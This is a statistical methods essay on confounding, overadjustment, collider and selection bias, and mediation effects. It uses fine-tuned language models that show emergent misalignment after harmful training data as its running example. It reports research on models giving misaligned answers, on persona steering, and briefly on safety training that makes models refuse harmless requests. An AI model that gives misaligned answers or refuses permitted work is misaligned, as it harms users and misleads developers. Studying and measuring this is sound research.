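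The time of measurement helps distinguish confounders from mediators. The toxicity of the starting model is a confounder, and the toxicity of the fine-tuned model is partly a mediator. In simulations by D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues, controlling for the earlier measurement gave the right total effect whether the covariate was purely a confounder or purely a mediator. But many studies measure the covariate only once. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls this the "confounder-mediator dilemma" and gives the example of research on exercise and health that records obesity only at the start, when it may be a cause of past inactivity, a result of it, or both. The tutorial mentions a common recommendation to report results with and without the adjustment.

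Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021), in *To adjust or not to adjust?*, worked out how large the error is either way when researchers can only measure a covariate after the treatment. In one of their numerical examples, the true total effect is 0.28. The estimate is 0.42 without adjustment, because of confounding, and 0.03 with it. (The second figure also reflects an unmeasured cause that the covariate shares with the outcome.)

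They also tested the formulas on data from 132 schoolchildren. They estimated how much a higher reading score in the first year of school raises the score two years later, with the children's skill with the sounds of words as the confounder. The estimate was 0.70 when they controlled for this skill as measured in year 1, 0.74 when they left it out, and 0.63 when they controlled for the year 2 measurement, so in this case not adjusting was better than adjusting late. All three estimates have wide margins of error, but the gaps between 0.70 and the other two are close to what the formulas predict.

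The late measurement is sometimes the better choice. Groenwold and colleagues tried 100,000 combinations of plausible effect sizes for a study of blood sugar and blood pressure in which researchers measured body mass index two months late. Controlling for the late measurement gave the smaller bias in 83 percent of them.

Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, identified two cases where controlling for a post-treatment variable may be advisable in an observational study. One is when the variable can plausibly stand in for an important pre-treatment variable that nobody measured, such as test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. For a downloaded model, a checkpoint saved very early in fine-tuning might serve the same purpose. The other is when the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment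 should barely affect. If models trained on harmful car advice used much more slang than the others, we might suspect that they had started out different. In both cases, Rosenbaum advises checking how the conclusion changes under a range of assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable.

Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) address this problem in an econometrics paper, *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*. Difference-in-differences measures the outcome before and after treatment and subtracts the average change in the untreated group from the average change in the treated group. The method relies on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the treatment. Often this is believable only for cases with similar covariates. When workers lose their jobs, for instance, economists would like to compare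 their earnings with those of other workers in the same occupation. But losing a job can change a person's occupation, which makes occupation a "bad control".

Caetano and colleagues show that dropping a bad control, as is usually advised, generally biases the estimate, and so does including it. If earnings in different occupations follow different trends, leaving out occupation removes a comparison the method needs. The right covariate would be the occupation each displaced worker would have had if they had kept their job, which nobody can observe.

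Their simplest solution is to control for the value from before the treatment. In the notation of the persona example, with ΔY for the change in the misalignment rate during fine-tuning, the average effect on the models trained on harmful data is

E[ΔY | X = 1] − E[m₀(M_before) | X = 1]

Here m₀(M_before) is the average change among models that started with the same persona reading and were then trained on sound data. The second term averages m₀ over the starting readings of the models trained on harmful data.

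In the confounder example, developers trained 200 downloaded models, using harmful data on 80 toxic starts and 20 clean ones, and sound data on 20 toxic starts and 80 clean ones. Suppose now that sound data lower the misalignment rate of toxic starts by 5 points and do not change that of clean ones, and that harmful data always produce a rate 10 points higher than sound data would have. Harmful data then raise the rate by 5 points for toxic starts and 10 points for clean ones. On average, the rate rises by 6 points in models trained on harmful data and falls by 1 point in the others, so ignoring the persona gives an effect of 7 points instead of the true 10.

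Controlling for the persona measured after training is no better. Suppose that harmful data turn every model toxic and sound data leave the persona unchanged. The only toxic models in the sound-data group are then the 20 that started toxic. These fell by 5 points, while the models trained on harmful data rose by 6, so the comparison gives an effect of 11 points. Controlling for the starting persona gives the correct effect of 10. With sound data, the models in the harmful-data group would be expected to fall by 4 points on average, because the 80 percent that started toxic would fall by 5 and the rest by 0. They rose by 6 instead, a difference of 10 points.

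This solution requires one of two assumptions about the covariate. The first is that, among models with the same starting persona, the personas of those that received harmful data would have developed like the others' if they had received sound data. The second is that the later persona doesn't help predict the trend once we know the starting one. If neither is plausible, Caetano and colleagues use further variables to estimate what the covariate would have been without the treatment. They apply their methods to the earnings workers lose through displacement, with a score for each worker's occupation as the bad control. Their estimates of the loss are about 30 percent smaller than those from either including the score or dropping it.

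Their methods need data on the same cases over time. Researchers who study language models can often collect the earlier data even after fine-tuning, whereas an economist cannot go back and interview workers before they lost their jobs. The developers of fine-tuned models usually name the starting model, and anyone can measure its persona if its weights are still available.

### Covariates that repeat the treatment or the outcome

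Some covariates are second measurements of the treatment. Suppose an analyst records the share of training examples that a human labeled harmful (X) and controls for the average harm score that another model gave the same examples. Both measure how harmful the training file is. If each has a reliability of 0.9, and true harmfulness has a correlation of 0.8 with misaligned answers, then each measurement has a correlation of 0.76 with the answers. When the analyst controls for one measurement, the other's partial correlation with the answers is only 0.27. The analyst might conclude that neither matters much, although harmfulness causes the entire association.

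Controlling for a second measurement of the outcome shrinks the correlation by the same arithmetic. If two graders score the same answers with the same reliability, the correlation between the training data and one grader's scores falls from 0.76 to 0.27 after controlling for the other's. Smit and colleagues cite a classification of overadjustment that puts consequences of the outcome in their own category. A persona reading taken while the model is writing also belongs in this category, because the words already written affect it. Recording activations before the first word of the answer avoids this problem.

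One useful check for a mediator is whether a researcher could change the covariate without changing the treatment. Steering can move a model along the persona direction without changing its training data, so the persona shift could be a mediator. A training file's harm score fails this check because changing the score requires changing the file.

### When the direct effect is the question

Controlling for the mediator is not overadjustment if the analyst set out to estimate the direct effect. Smit and colleagues stress that the term only makes sense relative to the effect a researcher wants to estimate, and the engineer with the persona monitor has a good reason to want the direct effect.

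But the adjusted coefficient is the direct effect only if we also assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Randomly assigning the training data makes the total effect credible without this assumption, but it doesn't ensure that the assumption holds, because the persona shift was not randomly assigned. For example, the number of training steps could vary between runs, move the persona and also damage the answers in some other way. A single coefficient will also fail to describe the direct effect if the persona's effect on the answers differs between harmful and sound data. Finally, the analyst needs to measure the mediator accurately, as the example with a reliability of 0.7 showed.

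An analyst with randomized training data can therefore report the unadjusted coefficient as the total effect and give the adjusted coefficient separately, with the assumptions needed to interpret it. In the example with correlations of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.72, the analyst would report that the data have a total effect of 0.72, and that all of it passes through the persona shift if nothing unmeasured affects both persona and answers.

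## Colliders and filtered samples

Even in a randomized experiment, the conclusion that the whole effect passes through the persona shift can be completely wrong if something unmeasured affects both the persona and the answers. The persona shift is then a collider, a common effect of two variables, in this case the treatment and the unmeasured factor. These two become associated once an analyst holds the persona shift fixed.

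### Berkson's hospital patients

Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) gives the classic example, an association between diabetes and gallbladder disease in hospital records. Suppose that 100 of a town's 1,000 inhabitants have diabetes, 100 have gallbladder disease, and the diseases are unrelated. Then 10 people have both, 90 have only diabetes and 90 have only gallbladder disease. If everyone with either disease goes to hospital and nobody else does, the hospital has 190 patients. Ten percent of its diabetic patients have gallbladder disease, the same rate as in the town. All of its other patients have gallbladder disease, since they would otherwise not be there. A researcher with only the hospital's records would conclude that diabetes protects people from gallbladder disease.

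Hardt and Recht call this effect "explaining away". Once we know that a patient has diabetes, we no longer need gallbladder disease to explain why they are in hospital.

Selection can also create a positive association. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a test by Sackett, who interviewed random samples of the general population about respiratory disease and locomotor disease (which affects movement). The odds ratio between the two diseases was 1.06, which is almost no association. Among people who had been in hospital in the previous six months, it was 4.06, because those with both diseases were especially likely to have been admitted.

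For two yes-or-no variables, a short formula covers both examples. Let s₁₁ be the probability that a case with both properties enters the sample, s₀₀ the probability for a case with neither, and s₁₀ and s₀₁ the probabilities for cases with only one. Then

odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in the population × (s₁₁ s₀₀) / (s₁₀ s₀₁)

In the imaginary town, s₀₀ is zero, so the odds ratio in the hospital is zero. In Sackett's data, the selection factor is about 3.8. The factor equals 1 if selection depends on only one of the two variables, or if each variable multiplies the chance of selection by the same amount whether or not the other is present. A factor of 1 means that selection doesn't change the odds ratio, but selecting cases by their outcome can still distort a difference in rates or averages.

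The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. Catalog of Bias describes two analyses of whether malaria makes a salmonella infection more likely among children in hospital. The odds ratio was 0.4 when researchers compared the salmonella patients with uninfected children, and 1.9 when they compared them with children who had other bacterial infections.

### Filtering is a form of controlling

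A researcher who studies only hospital patients has held hospital admission at a single value. Every filter holds a variable fixed in this way. If S is 1 for the cases a researcher keeps and 0 for the rest, then analyzing the kept cases controls for S by looking at only one of its two groups. This is easy to miss because S does not appear as a covariate in the regression.

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that many biases with different names in epidemiology share this structure. In each, researchers condition on a common effect of the treatment (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it).

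One of their examples is a trial of an HIV drug that has no effect on whether patients develop AIDS. Side effects make some treated patients drop out. Patients with badly damaged immune systems also tend to drop out, because they are too ill to attend. A treated patient who stays in the trial despite the side effects probably has less immune damage than average, so the drug appears to protect the patients who remain.

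Randomization doesn't prevent this, because patients drop out after the coin flip. A larger trial doesn't help either, because the association isn't due to chance and so doesn't shrink as the sample grows. But if people decide whether to volunteer before the coin flip, their decision cannot bias the comparison between the groups. Similarly, researchers studying language models can safely choose the prompts before they train the models, but they risk bias when they drop answers afterwards.

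### A mediator that carries nothing

Return to the 40 fine-tuned models, and suppose that researchers randomly assign the share of harmful examples in the training data (X). The number of training steps (U) also varies from run to run, and nobody records it. More steps shift the persona further (M) and also make the answers worse (Y), but by some other route. Let X, U and a noise term e be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

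M = X + U + e
Y = 0.5X + U

M does not appear in the equation for Y, so steering the persona would not change the answers. The true effect of X is 0.5, and all of it is direct.

A regression of Y on X alone gives 0.5, as it should. To find what happens when the analyst adds M, we need the variances of X and M, which are 1 and 3, and the covariances, which are 1 for X and M, 0.5 for X and Y, and 1.5 for M and Y. The two regression coefficients must then satisfy

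b_X + b_M = 0.5
b_X + 3b_M = 1.5

The solution is b_M = 0.5 and b_X = 0. Since X raises M by 1 and M seems to raise Y by 0.5, the usual estimate of the indirect effect is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the total effect. In a mediation analysis, the persona shift would appear to mediate 100 percent of the effect, although it mediates none of it.

If two models have the same M but one has an X that is higher by 1, its U + e must be lower by 1. Because U and e vary equally, U is lower by 0.5 on average. This lowers Y by 0.5, which cancels the 0.5 that X adds. On the causal graph, M is a collider on the path X → M ← U → Y, and controlling for M opens this path.

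The effect cancels exactly because of the particular numbers in this example. With a direct effect of 0.3, the adjusted coefficient would be −0.2, and harmful data would seem to improve the answers of models with the same persona. If extra steps improved the answers instead, so that Y = 0.5X − U, the adjusted coefficient would be 1, twice the true effect.

The analyst cannot detect the mistake in the data. Consider a program in which the persona really does carry the whole effect:

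M = X + noise with variance 2
Y = 0.5M + noise with variance 0.5

If all the noise is normally distributed, this program produces the same joint distribution of X, M and Y as the earlier one, and X is random in both. Steering would tell them apart, because raising M by 1 raises Y by 0.5 in this program and has no effect in the earlier one. Recording the number of steps would also work. With U in the regression, the coefficients are 0.5 for X and 0 for M.

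*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022), a post on the blog Data Colada, simulates the same failure, in which a mediator that carries none of the effect seems to carry all of it. Simonsohn explains it with a calculus course that randomly assigns some students to have weekly quizzes. Quizzes may improve exam grades by making students study more. But students who love math also study more, and they do other things that improve their grades. Suppose two students each studied for 28 hours and only one had quizzes. The other studied just as much without being pushed, so she probably loves math more, and we should expect her to get the better grade. Among students with equal study time, those who had quizzes should therefore tend to get lower grades.

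Simonsohn thinks this problem probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses in behavioral science. Researchers who propose a mediator expect M and Y to be related, and he argues that they should also expect other causes to relate them. There are fewer possible causes of this kind among copies of one model trained with identical settings than among students or in a study that pools several base models.

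### The birth-weight paradox

In epidemiology, a collider has made smoking during pregnancy look beneficial. Among American babies born in 1991, those whose mothers smoked were more likely to have a low birth weight and to die in infancy. But among babies with a low birth weight, the death rate for those whose mothers smoked was 0.79 times the rate for those whose mothers didn't.

Causal graphs show that shared causes of birth weight and infant death can produce the reversal, without the benefit to small babies that one explanation attributed to smoking. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking may explain the low weight. If she did not, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as a birth defect, which may be far more dangerous.

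The invented figures below illustrate this for two groups of babies, one whose mothers smoke and one whose mothers do not. In each group, 100 babies have a serious defect that always makes them small. Of the other 10,000, 4 percent are small if the mother does not smoke and 12 percent if she does. Smoking adds one percentage point to every baby's risk of death, and birth weight does not affect that risk.

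| | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with a defect (all small) | 100, of whom 30 die | 100, of whom 31 die |
| Small babies without a defect | 400, of whom 4 die | 1,200, of whom 24 die |
| Babies of normal weight | 9,600, of whom 96 die | 8,800, of whom 176 die |
| Death rate among all babies | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Death rate among small babies | 6.8% | 4.2% |

Smoking harms every baby in the table, yet small babies die less often if their mothers smoke, because about 8 percent of smokers' small babies have the defect, compared with 20 percent of nonsmokers'.

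The reversal requires a strong unmeasured cause. If the defect killed 5 percent of nonsmokers' babies instead of 30 percent, the death rates among small babies would be 1.8 percent for nonsmokers and 2.3 percent for smokers. The estimated effect of smoking would be too low but would have the right sign.

Researchers disagree about whether collider bias is strong enough to explain a similar puzzle, in which obese cancer patients seem to do better than others. Obesity and smoking both raise the risk of cancer, so among cancer patients, those who are not obese are more likely to be smokers. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* cites work by Banack and Kaufman on how selecting cancer patients makes confounding by smoking worse. It also cites calculations by Sperrin and colleagues in which the bias is too small to explain the paradox. A collider in a causal graph shows that bias is possible, but the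 size of the bias depends on how strong the causal effects are.

### M-bias

Controlling for a collider can cause bias even if neither the treatment X nor the outcome Y affects it. In M-bias, the covariate Z is a collider on the path X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, which stays closed until an analyst controls for Z.

Hernán and colleagues give an example in which the covariate is the decision to take part in a study of smoking and heart disease. People with a healthy lifestyle smoke less and may be more willing to volunteer. People with a family history of heart disease are at greater risk of it and may also be more willing to volunteer. Among volunteers, lifestyle and family history become associated, which distorts the comparison between smokers and nonsmokers.

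D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues cite theoretical work that found M-bias is sensitive to any departure from this structure. For instance, if Z also directly affects the treatment and the outcome, leaving it out causes confounding, which may be a larger error than the M-bias from adjusting for it.

### Dropping incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that some of its answers are gibberish. Researchers who study emergent misalignment therefore usually ask a grader model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. They commonly count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains this rule by noting that gibberish and refusals might also score low on alignment.

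Researchers can divide the number of such answers either by all answers or by the coherent ones. The two rates are related by

P(misaligned and coherent | X) = P(misaligned | coherent, X) × P(coherent | X)

Dividing by all answers redefines the outcome as "the model gave a coherent, misaligned answer". Every answer stays in the analysis, so if the training data was randomly assigned, the difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the effect on that outcome. Dividing by only the coherent answers selects cases by coherence, which the training may have changed.

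Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 provocative questions, and 20 of its answers are misaligned, all of them to provocative questions. Its misalignment rate is 10 percent. Further training then garbles half of its answers to the easy questions but doesn't change its values. The misalignment rate among coherent answers rises to 20 out of 150, or 13 percent, while the rate among all answers stays at 10 percent.

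Comparing the models question by question would remove the bias in this case, because the type of question is the only thing that affects both coherence and misalignment. This comparison would not help if coherence and misalignment both depended on something that varies between answers to the same question.

The choice of denominator makes a visible difference in *Position* (2026), which measures emergent misalignment in models trained on two datasets without malicious content, one of aesthetic preferences and the other of scatological ones. Each model answered each of eight questions 150 times, for a total of 1,200 answers.

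| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned and coherent | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% | 4.5% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% | 3.9% |

*Position* reports its rates as shares of coherent answers, and these differ by 1.4 percentage points. As shares of all answers, the rates differ by only 0.6 points, so more than half of the gap comes from the aesthetic model giving fewer coherent answers. The reported rates are not necessarily biased, since they correctly describe the coherent answers, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to the datasets' different effects on the model's values. The same caution applies when *Position* compares its rates with the 4.01 percent that other researchers found after training on misaligned code.

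The redefined outcome can also mislead readers. When Nadaf steered an untouched model along persona directions, the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned rose with steering strength to 45.4 percent. At least 98 percent of answers in this range were coherent, so the choice of denominator hardly matters there. At the next higher strength, the share fell because the model was losing the ability to write coherently. Among the answers that were still coherent, 87 percent were misaligned. The fall is a real effect on the outcome as defined, but readers can see its cause because Nadaf also reports the rate among coherent answers.

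Another check is to vary the cut-offs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recalculates its scores with a grid of cut-offs for coherence and alignment and compares the resulting model rankings. If the rankings agree closely, they do not depend on the exact cut-offs. But they could still all share a bias, since each version drops the least coherent answers.

Some studies apply several filters in a row. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) drop answers that consist of code or recipes, then those with a coherence score of 50 or less, and finally those without a score, such as refusals. One treatment is a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, which could easily change how many answers look like code. With this prompt, GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time, compared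 with less than 0.4 percent without the prompt. The filters could bias this comparison, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap. They would have to drop about 98 percent of the answers given with the Python prompt before the remaining misaligned ones made up only 0.4 percent of all answers given with it.

### Filters on topic and length

Nadaf also measured whether models still gave bad advice on the topic of their training data, counting only coherent answers on that topic. The number of answers that passed this filter differed by more than a factor of three between an ordinary fine-tuned model and one trained with the persona directions blocked, so blocking the directions changed which answers were in the sample. The size of the resulting distortion in the comparison is unknown, and Nadaf lists it as a limitation.

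In a separate check on 700 answers from a steered model, excluding answers on topics close to the training data lowered the misalignment rate from 58.3 to 50.4 percent. The estimated effect of stronger steering also fell, from a slope of 2.97 to 2.56, but stayed clearly above zero.

A filter can depend on the outcome without anyone intending it. To build a test set, Nadaf paired misaligned answers with aligned ones of similar length. Nadaf first allowed a difference of at most 16 tokens, then 32, but both limits excluded the most strongly misaligned answers because these tended to be long. Nadaf noticed the problem and raised the limit to 96 tokens.

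### Keeping only correct trials or answered requests

Researchers who look for knowledge inside a model often keep only the questions it answered correctly, which can produce the same kind of error as in Berkson's hospital. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and researchers test whether a hint changes how often they can detect this knowledge in its activations. The hint actually has no effect on detection. The model always answers correctly when it has stored the answer. When it hasn't, it is right 25 percent of the time without the hint and 75 percent with it.

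Without the hint, the model gets 55 questions right, and its knowledge covers 40 of them, or 73 percent. With the hint, it gets 85 right, and its knowledge covers the same 40, or 47 percent. Researchers who kept only the correct trials would conclude that hints suppress the model's knowledge. If they kept all the trials, they would find that its knowledge covers 40 percent of the questions in both conditions.

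This example shows that the bias can occur, but not that it has affected any particular study. Sometimes the filter is part of the research question. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) tests whether two models that both fail a multiple-choice question tend to choose the same wrong option, so it has to exclude questions that either model got right. It estimates how often the two would agree by chance from the wrong answers that other models gave to the same question, which accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. The result describes the questions that both models failed and may not hold for questions in general.

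Excluding refusals raises a similar problem. If safety training makes a model refuse many harmless requests, harmful requests will make up a larger share of those it still answers. The share of harmful replies among its answers can then rise even if the model gives no more harmful replies than before. Researchers can avoid this by counting refusals as harmless and dividing by all requests. This measures how often the model gives a harmful reply, which is often what a developer cares about most. Splitting answers by the content of a model's written reasoning carries the same risk, because training can change the reasoning too.

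### Studying only released models

Outside researchers can usually study only the models that developers choose to release. If developers hold back models that behave badly, the sample depends on the outcome.

In the earlier example, models give misaligned answers 10 percent of the time after a clean start and 30 percent after a toxic one, and harmful training data add 10 points. If half of the starting models are toxic and a coin flip decides which data each model gets, models trained on sound data average 20 percent and those trained on harmful data average 30 percent. The 10-point difference matches the true effect.

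If developers release only models with a rate below 35 percent, they hold back every model with both a toxic start and harmful data, because those models have a rate of 40 percent. The released models trained on sound data still average 20 percent. But the released models trained on harmful data all had clean starts, so they also average 20 percent, and the effect of harmful data disappears.

Outside researchers could recover the 10 points by comparing only models with clean starts, if they knew which models those were. To find out how much real release decisions distort such comparisons, they would need data on the models that developers held back.

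## Direct and indirect effects: definitions and assumptions

Harmful training data might do little damage while a model's persona stays the same but a great deal once the persona has shifted. In that case, no single coefficient describes the direct effect, and "direct effect" could refer to several quantities that differ in size and use.

Most researchers use definitions from two papers. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the pure direct effect, which is the effect a treatment would have if it did not affect the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) called this the natural direct effect and defined a corresponding indirect effect, without assuming linear equations.

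### Combining two histories

Let M(0) be the persona shift that a copy of the model would have after training on sound data, and M(1) the shift it would have after harmful data. Y(x, m) is the copy's misalignment rate if it trains on data x and a researcher forces its persona to the value m. Putting one inside the other gives

Y(x, M(x′))

which is the rate after training on data x, with the persona at the value it would have had after training on data x′. If x and x′ are the same, this is just what normally happens. Y(1, M(1)) is the ordinary misalignment rate after training on harmful data. Y(1, M(0)) is odder, because the copy trains on harmful data while its persona stays where sound data would have left it. Stata's *mediate intro*, a manual entry for a statistics program, calls averages of this kind "cross-world", since they take the treatment from one possible history and the mediator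 from another.

Suppose the averages over all copies are as follows (invented numbers).

| | Persona as after sound data, M(0) | Persona as after harmful data, M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on sound data | 10% | 20% |
| Trained on harmful data | 15% | 50% |

All the effects are differences between these cells.

| Effect | Definition | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 40 |
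| Natural direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 5 |
| Natural indirect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 35 |
| Pure indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 10 |
| Interaction | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) | 25 |
| Controlled direct, at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 5 or 30 |

The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the data switches from sound to harmful while each copy keeps the persona that sound data would have given it. Pearl compares this to a US court's test for employment discrimination, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

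Both indirect effects measure the damage from shifting the persona from M(0) to M(1) while the training data stay the same. The natural indirect effect, for copies trained on harmful data, is 35 points, and the pure indirect effect, for copies trained on sound data, is 10 points. The 25-point difference is the interaction, the extra damage that occurs only when the data and the persona change together.

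Indirect effects puzzled earlier researchers because we can't isolate one by holding variables fixed. Holding the persona fixed blocks the indirect path, but the direct path has no variable to hold fixed. Pearl's solution is to keep the treatment unchanged and give the mediator the value it would have had under the other treatment. In a hiring example, he imagines a law that stops employers from learning an applicant's gender. Any effect of gender on hiring that remained would come through qualifications, so the indirect effect predicts its size.

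### Where to hold the mediator

To find the controlled direct effect, a researcher forces the persona to the same value m in every copy and compares the two kinds of data. Suppose the persona is either off or on, and sound data always leave it off while harmful data always turn it on. The controlled direct effect is 15 − 10 = 5 points with the persona forced off and 50 − 20 = 30 points with it forced on.

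The 5-point figure is useful to a developer who can keep the persona off in every released model. The 30-point figure is useful for models whose persona is already on for another reason, such as a user's system prompt.

In this example the natural direct effect happens to equal the controlled direct effect with the persona off. That changes if the persona varies among copies that received the same data. Suppose it is on in 20 percent of copies after sound data and in 80 percent after harmful data, for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the answers. The percentages in the first table now describe copies whose persona is off (left column) or on (right column). The natural direct effect averages the two controlled effects according to how common each state is after sound data:

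0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points

The total effect is now 31 points, the natural indirect effect 21, the pure indirect effect 6 and the interaction 15. The controlled direct effects are still 5 and 30, because they don't depend on how often the persona is on.

In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin, the drug has no natural direct effect on that patient, because without treatment the patient would take no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches without losing the drug's benefit needs the natural direct effect, averaged over patients who take different amounts of aspirin for their own reasons.

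### One name for two quantities

Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the 35 points in the first example, and others use it for the 10 points. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflict in a footnote. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at its reference value, which here means sound data, so he would report 10. VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment on, which is 35. The paper and the table above both follow VanderWeele.

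Other authors call the 10 points the "pure natural indirect effect" and the 35 points the "total natural indirect effect". Their "total natural direct effect" is the effect of the data with the persona at M(1), which is 30 points in the first example. The names matter because each indirect effect sums to the total effect of 40 points with only one of the direct effects, as 5 + 35 or 30 + 10. Adding Pearl's direct effect of 5 to his indirect effect of 10 gives 15, which leaves out the interaction.

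Pearl gets around this by subtracting the direct effect of the reverse change. Switching from harmful back to sound data, with the persona held at M(1), changes the rate by 20 − 50 = −30 points. The total effect is the pure indirect effect minus this reverse direct effect, or 10 − (−30) = 40 points. In linear models without interaction, reversing the treatment only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

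### Why one "percent mediated" figure misleads

Researchers often report the share of an effect that a mediator explains. In the first example, the persona mediates 35/40 = 87.5 percent of the effect based on the natural indirect effect and 10/40 = 25 percent based on the pure one. Both figures are correct. Keeping the persona at M(0) during harmful training would prevent 87.5 percent of the damage, while shifting it to M(1) after sound training would reproduce only 25 percent of the damage.

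The 25 points of interaction cause the disagreement. They appear only when the harmful data and the shifted persona are both present, so assigning them to one pathway is a matter of convention. Reporting all three parts is more informative: 5 points from the data alone, 10 from the persona alone and 25 from the combination.

In an extreme case, the entire effect comes from the treatment and the mediator acting together. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect on the disease alone. The direct effect and the indirect effect in Pearl's sense are therefore both zero, but the total effect is not. Under VanderWeele's definition, the proteins mediate 100 percent of the effect.

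A percentage also makes little sense if the pathways have effects with opposite signs. In the earlier example of computing power and agreement with users' false statements, the two pathways cancel, so the total effect is zero and the mediated share is undefined. A total effect slightly above zero could give a share of several thousand percent.

### The product of coefficients

The older way to split an effect uses two regressions. The first predicts the mediator from the treatment, and the second predicts the outcome from both:

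M = β₀ + β₁X + noise
Y = θ₀ + θ₁X + θ₂M + noise

The direct effect is θ₁ and the indirect effect is the product β₁θ₂. Adding an interaction term θ₃XM to the second equation shows what this leaves out. If the equations are correct and nothing confounds them, the effects of moving X from 0 to 1 are

controlled direct effect at m = θ₁ + θ₃m
natural direct effect = θ₁ + θ₃β₀
pure indirect effect = β₁θ₂
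natural indirect effect = β₁(θ₂ + θ₃)
interaction = β₁θ₃

When θ₃ = 0, the two formulas for direct effects are identical, and so are the two for indirect effects. According to the Stata manual, the two-regression and potential-outcomes methods then give the same results.

Otherwise, the product can differ from both indirect effects, as it does in the example where the persona is on in 20 percent of copies after sound data and 80 percent after harmful data. With equal numbers of both kinds of copy, a regression without an interaction term averages the persona's effect after sound data (10 points) and after harmful data (35 points), giving θ₂ = 22.5. Harmful data raise the share of copies with the persona on by 0.6, so the product is 0.6 × 22.5 = 13.5 points. But the pure indirect effect is 6 points and the natural indirect effect is 21. The analyst would report that the persona mediates 44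 percent of the total effect, when the correct figure is 19 percent for the pure indirect effect and 68 percent for the natural indirect effect.

Lange, Vansteelandt and Bekaert (2012) describe the standard approach as correct for linear models without interactions and "fundamentally flawed otherwise". An interaction term is easy to add, so there is little excuse for omitting it when a study has enough cases to estimate it.

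### What has to be true

Estimating these effects from data requires assumptions beyond the definitions. The review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* lists four assumptions about confounding and which effects require each one. In the table, C stands for covariates measured before the treatment, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols, given C | Effects that need it |
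|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome | Y(x, m) ⊥ X | All |
| No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome | Y(x, m) ⊥ M among cases with X = x | Controlled direct, natural direct and both indirect |
| No unmeasured confounding of treatment and mediator | M(x) ⊥ X | Natural direct and both indirect |
| Cross-world independence | Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x′) | Natural direct and both indirect |

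If all four hold, the average of any nested outcome follows from observed data:

E[Y(x, M(x′))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | x, m, c] P(m | x′, c) P(c)

The formula takes the average outcome at each value of the mediator among cases with treatment x, and weights it by how common that value is among similar cases with treatment x′. We used this formula to get the 10-point natural direct effect above.

Randomly assigning the training data rules out confounding between the data and either the persona or the answers, but not between the persona and the answers. That remaining confounding made the split between direct and indirect effects completely wrong in the collider example with unrecorded training steps. Robins and Greenland showed that randomizing only the treatment cannot separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn.

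The formula also requires positivity, meaning that some copies trained on harmful data must have persona readings like those found after sound data. If sound data always leave the persona off and harmful data always turn it on, ordinary training runs give only the 10 and 50 percent in the first table. To find the 15 and 20 percent, a researcher has to force the persona to a value the training would not have produced.

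Consistency is the assumption that forcing the persona to a value has the same effect as training that happens to leave it there. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* separately requires a cross-world version, in which Y(x, M(x′)) equals Y(x, m) whenever M(x′) equals m. The assumption could fail for a language model, because steering moves the activations along one direction, whereas training may reach the same reading along that direction while also changing much else.

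### The cross-world assumption

Cross-world independence is the hardest of the four assumptions to defend because it concerns two outcomes that never occur together. For instance, it requires that a copy's response to harmful data with the persona on be unrelated to whether its persona would have been on after sound data.

Suppose this is false in the example with 20 and 80 percent. Call the 20 percent of copies whose persona would be on even after sound data "fragile". After harmful training with the persona on, fragile copies give misaligned answers 90 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. The average is still 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 percent. In every other combination of training data and persona state, the two groups give misaligned answers at the same rate, and harmful data turn the persona on in 80 percent of each group.

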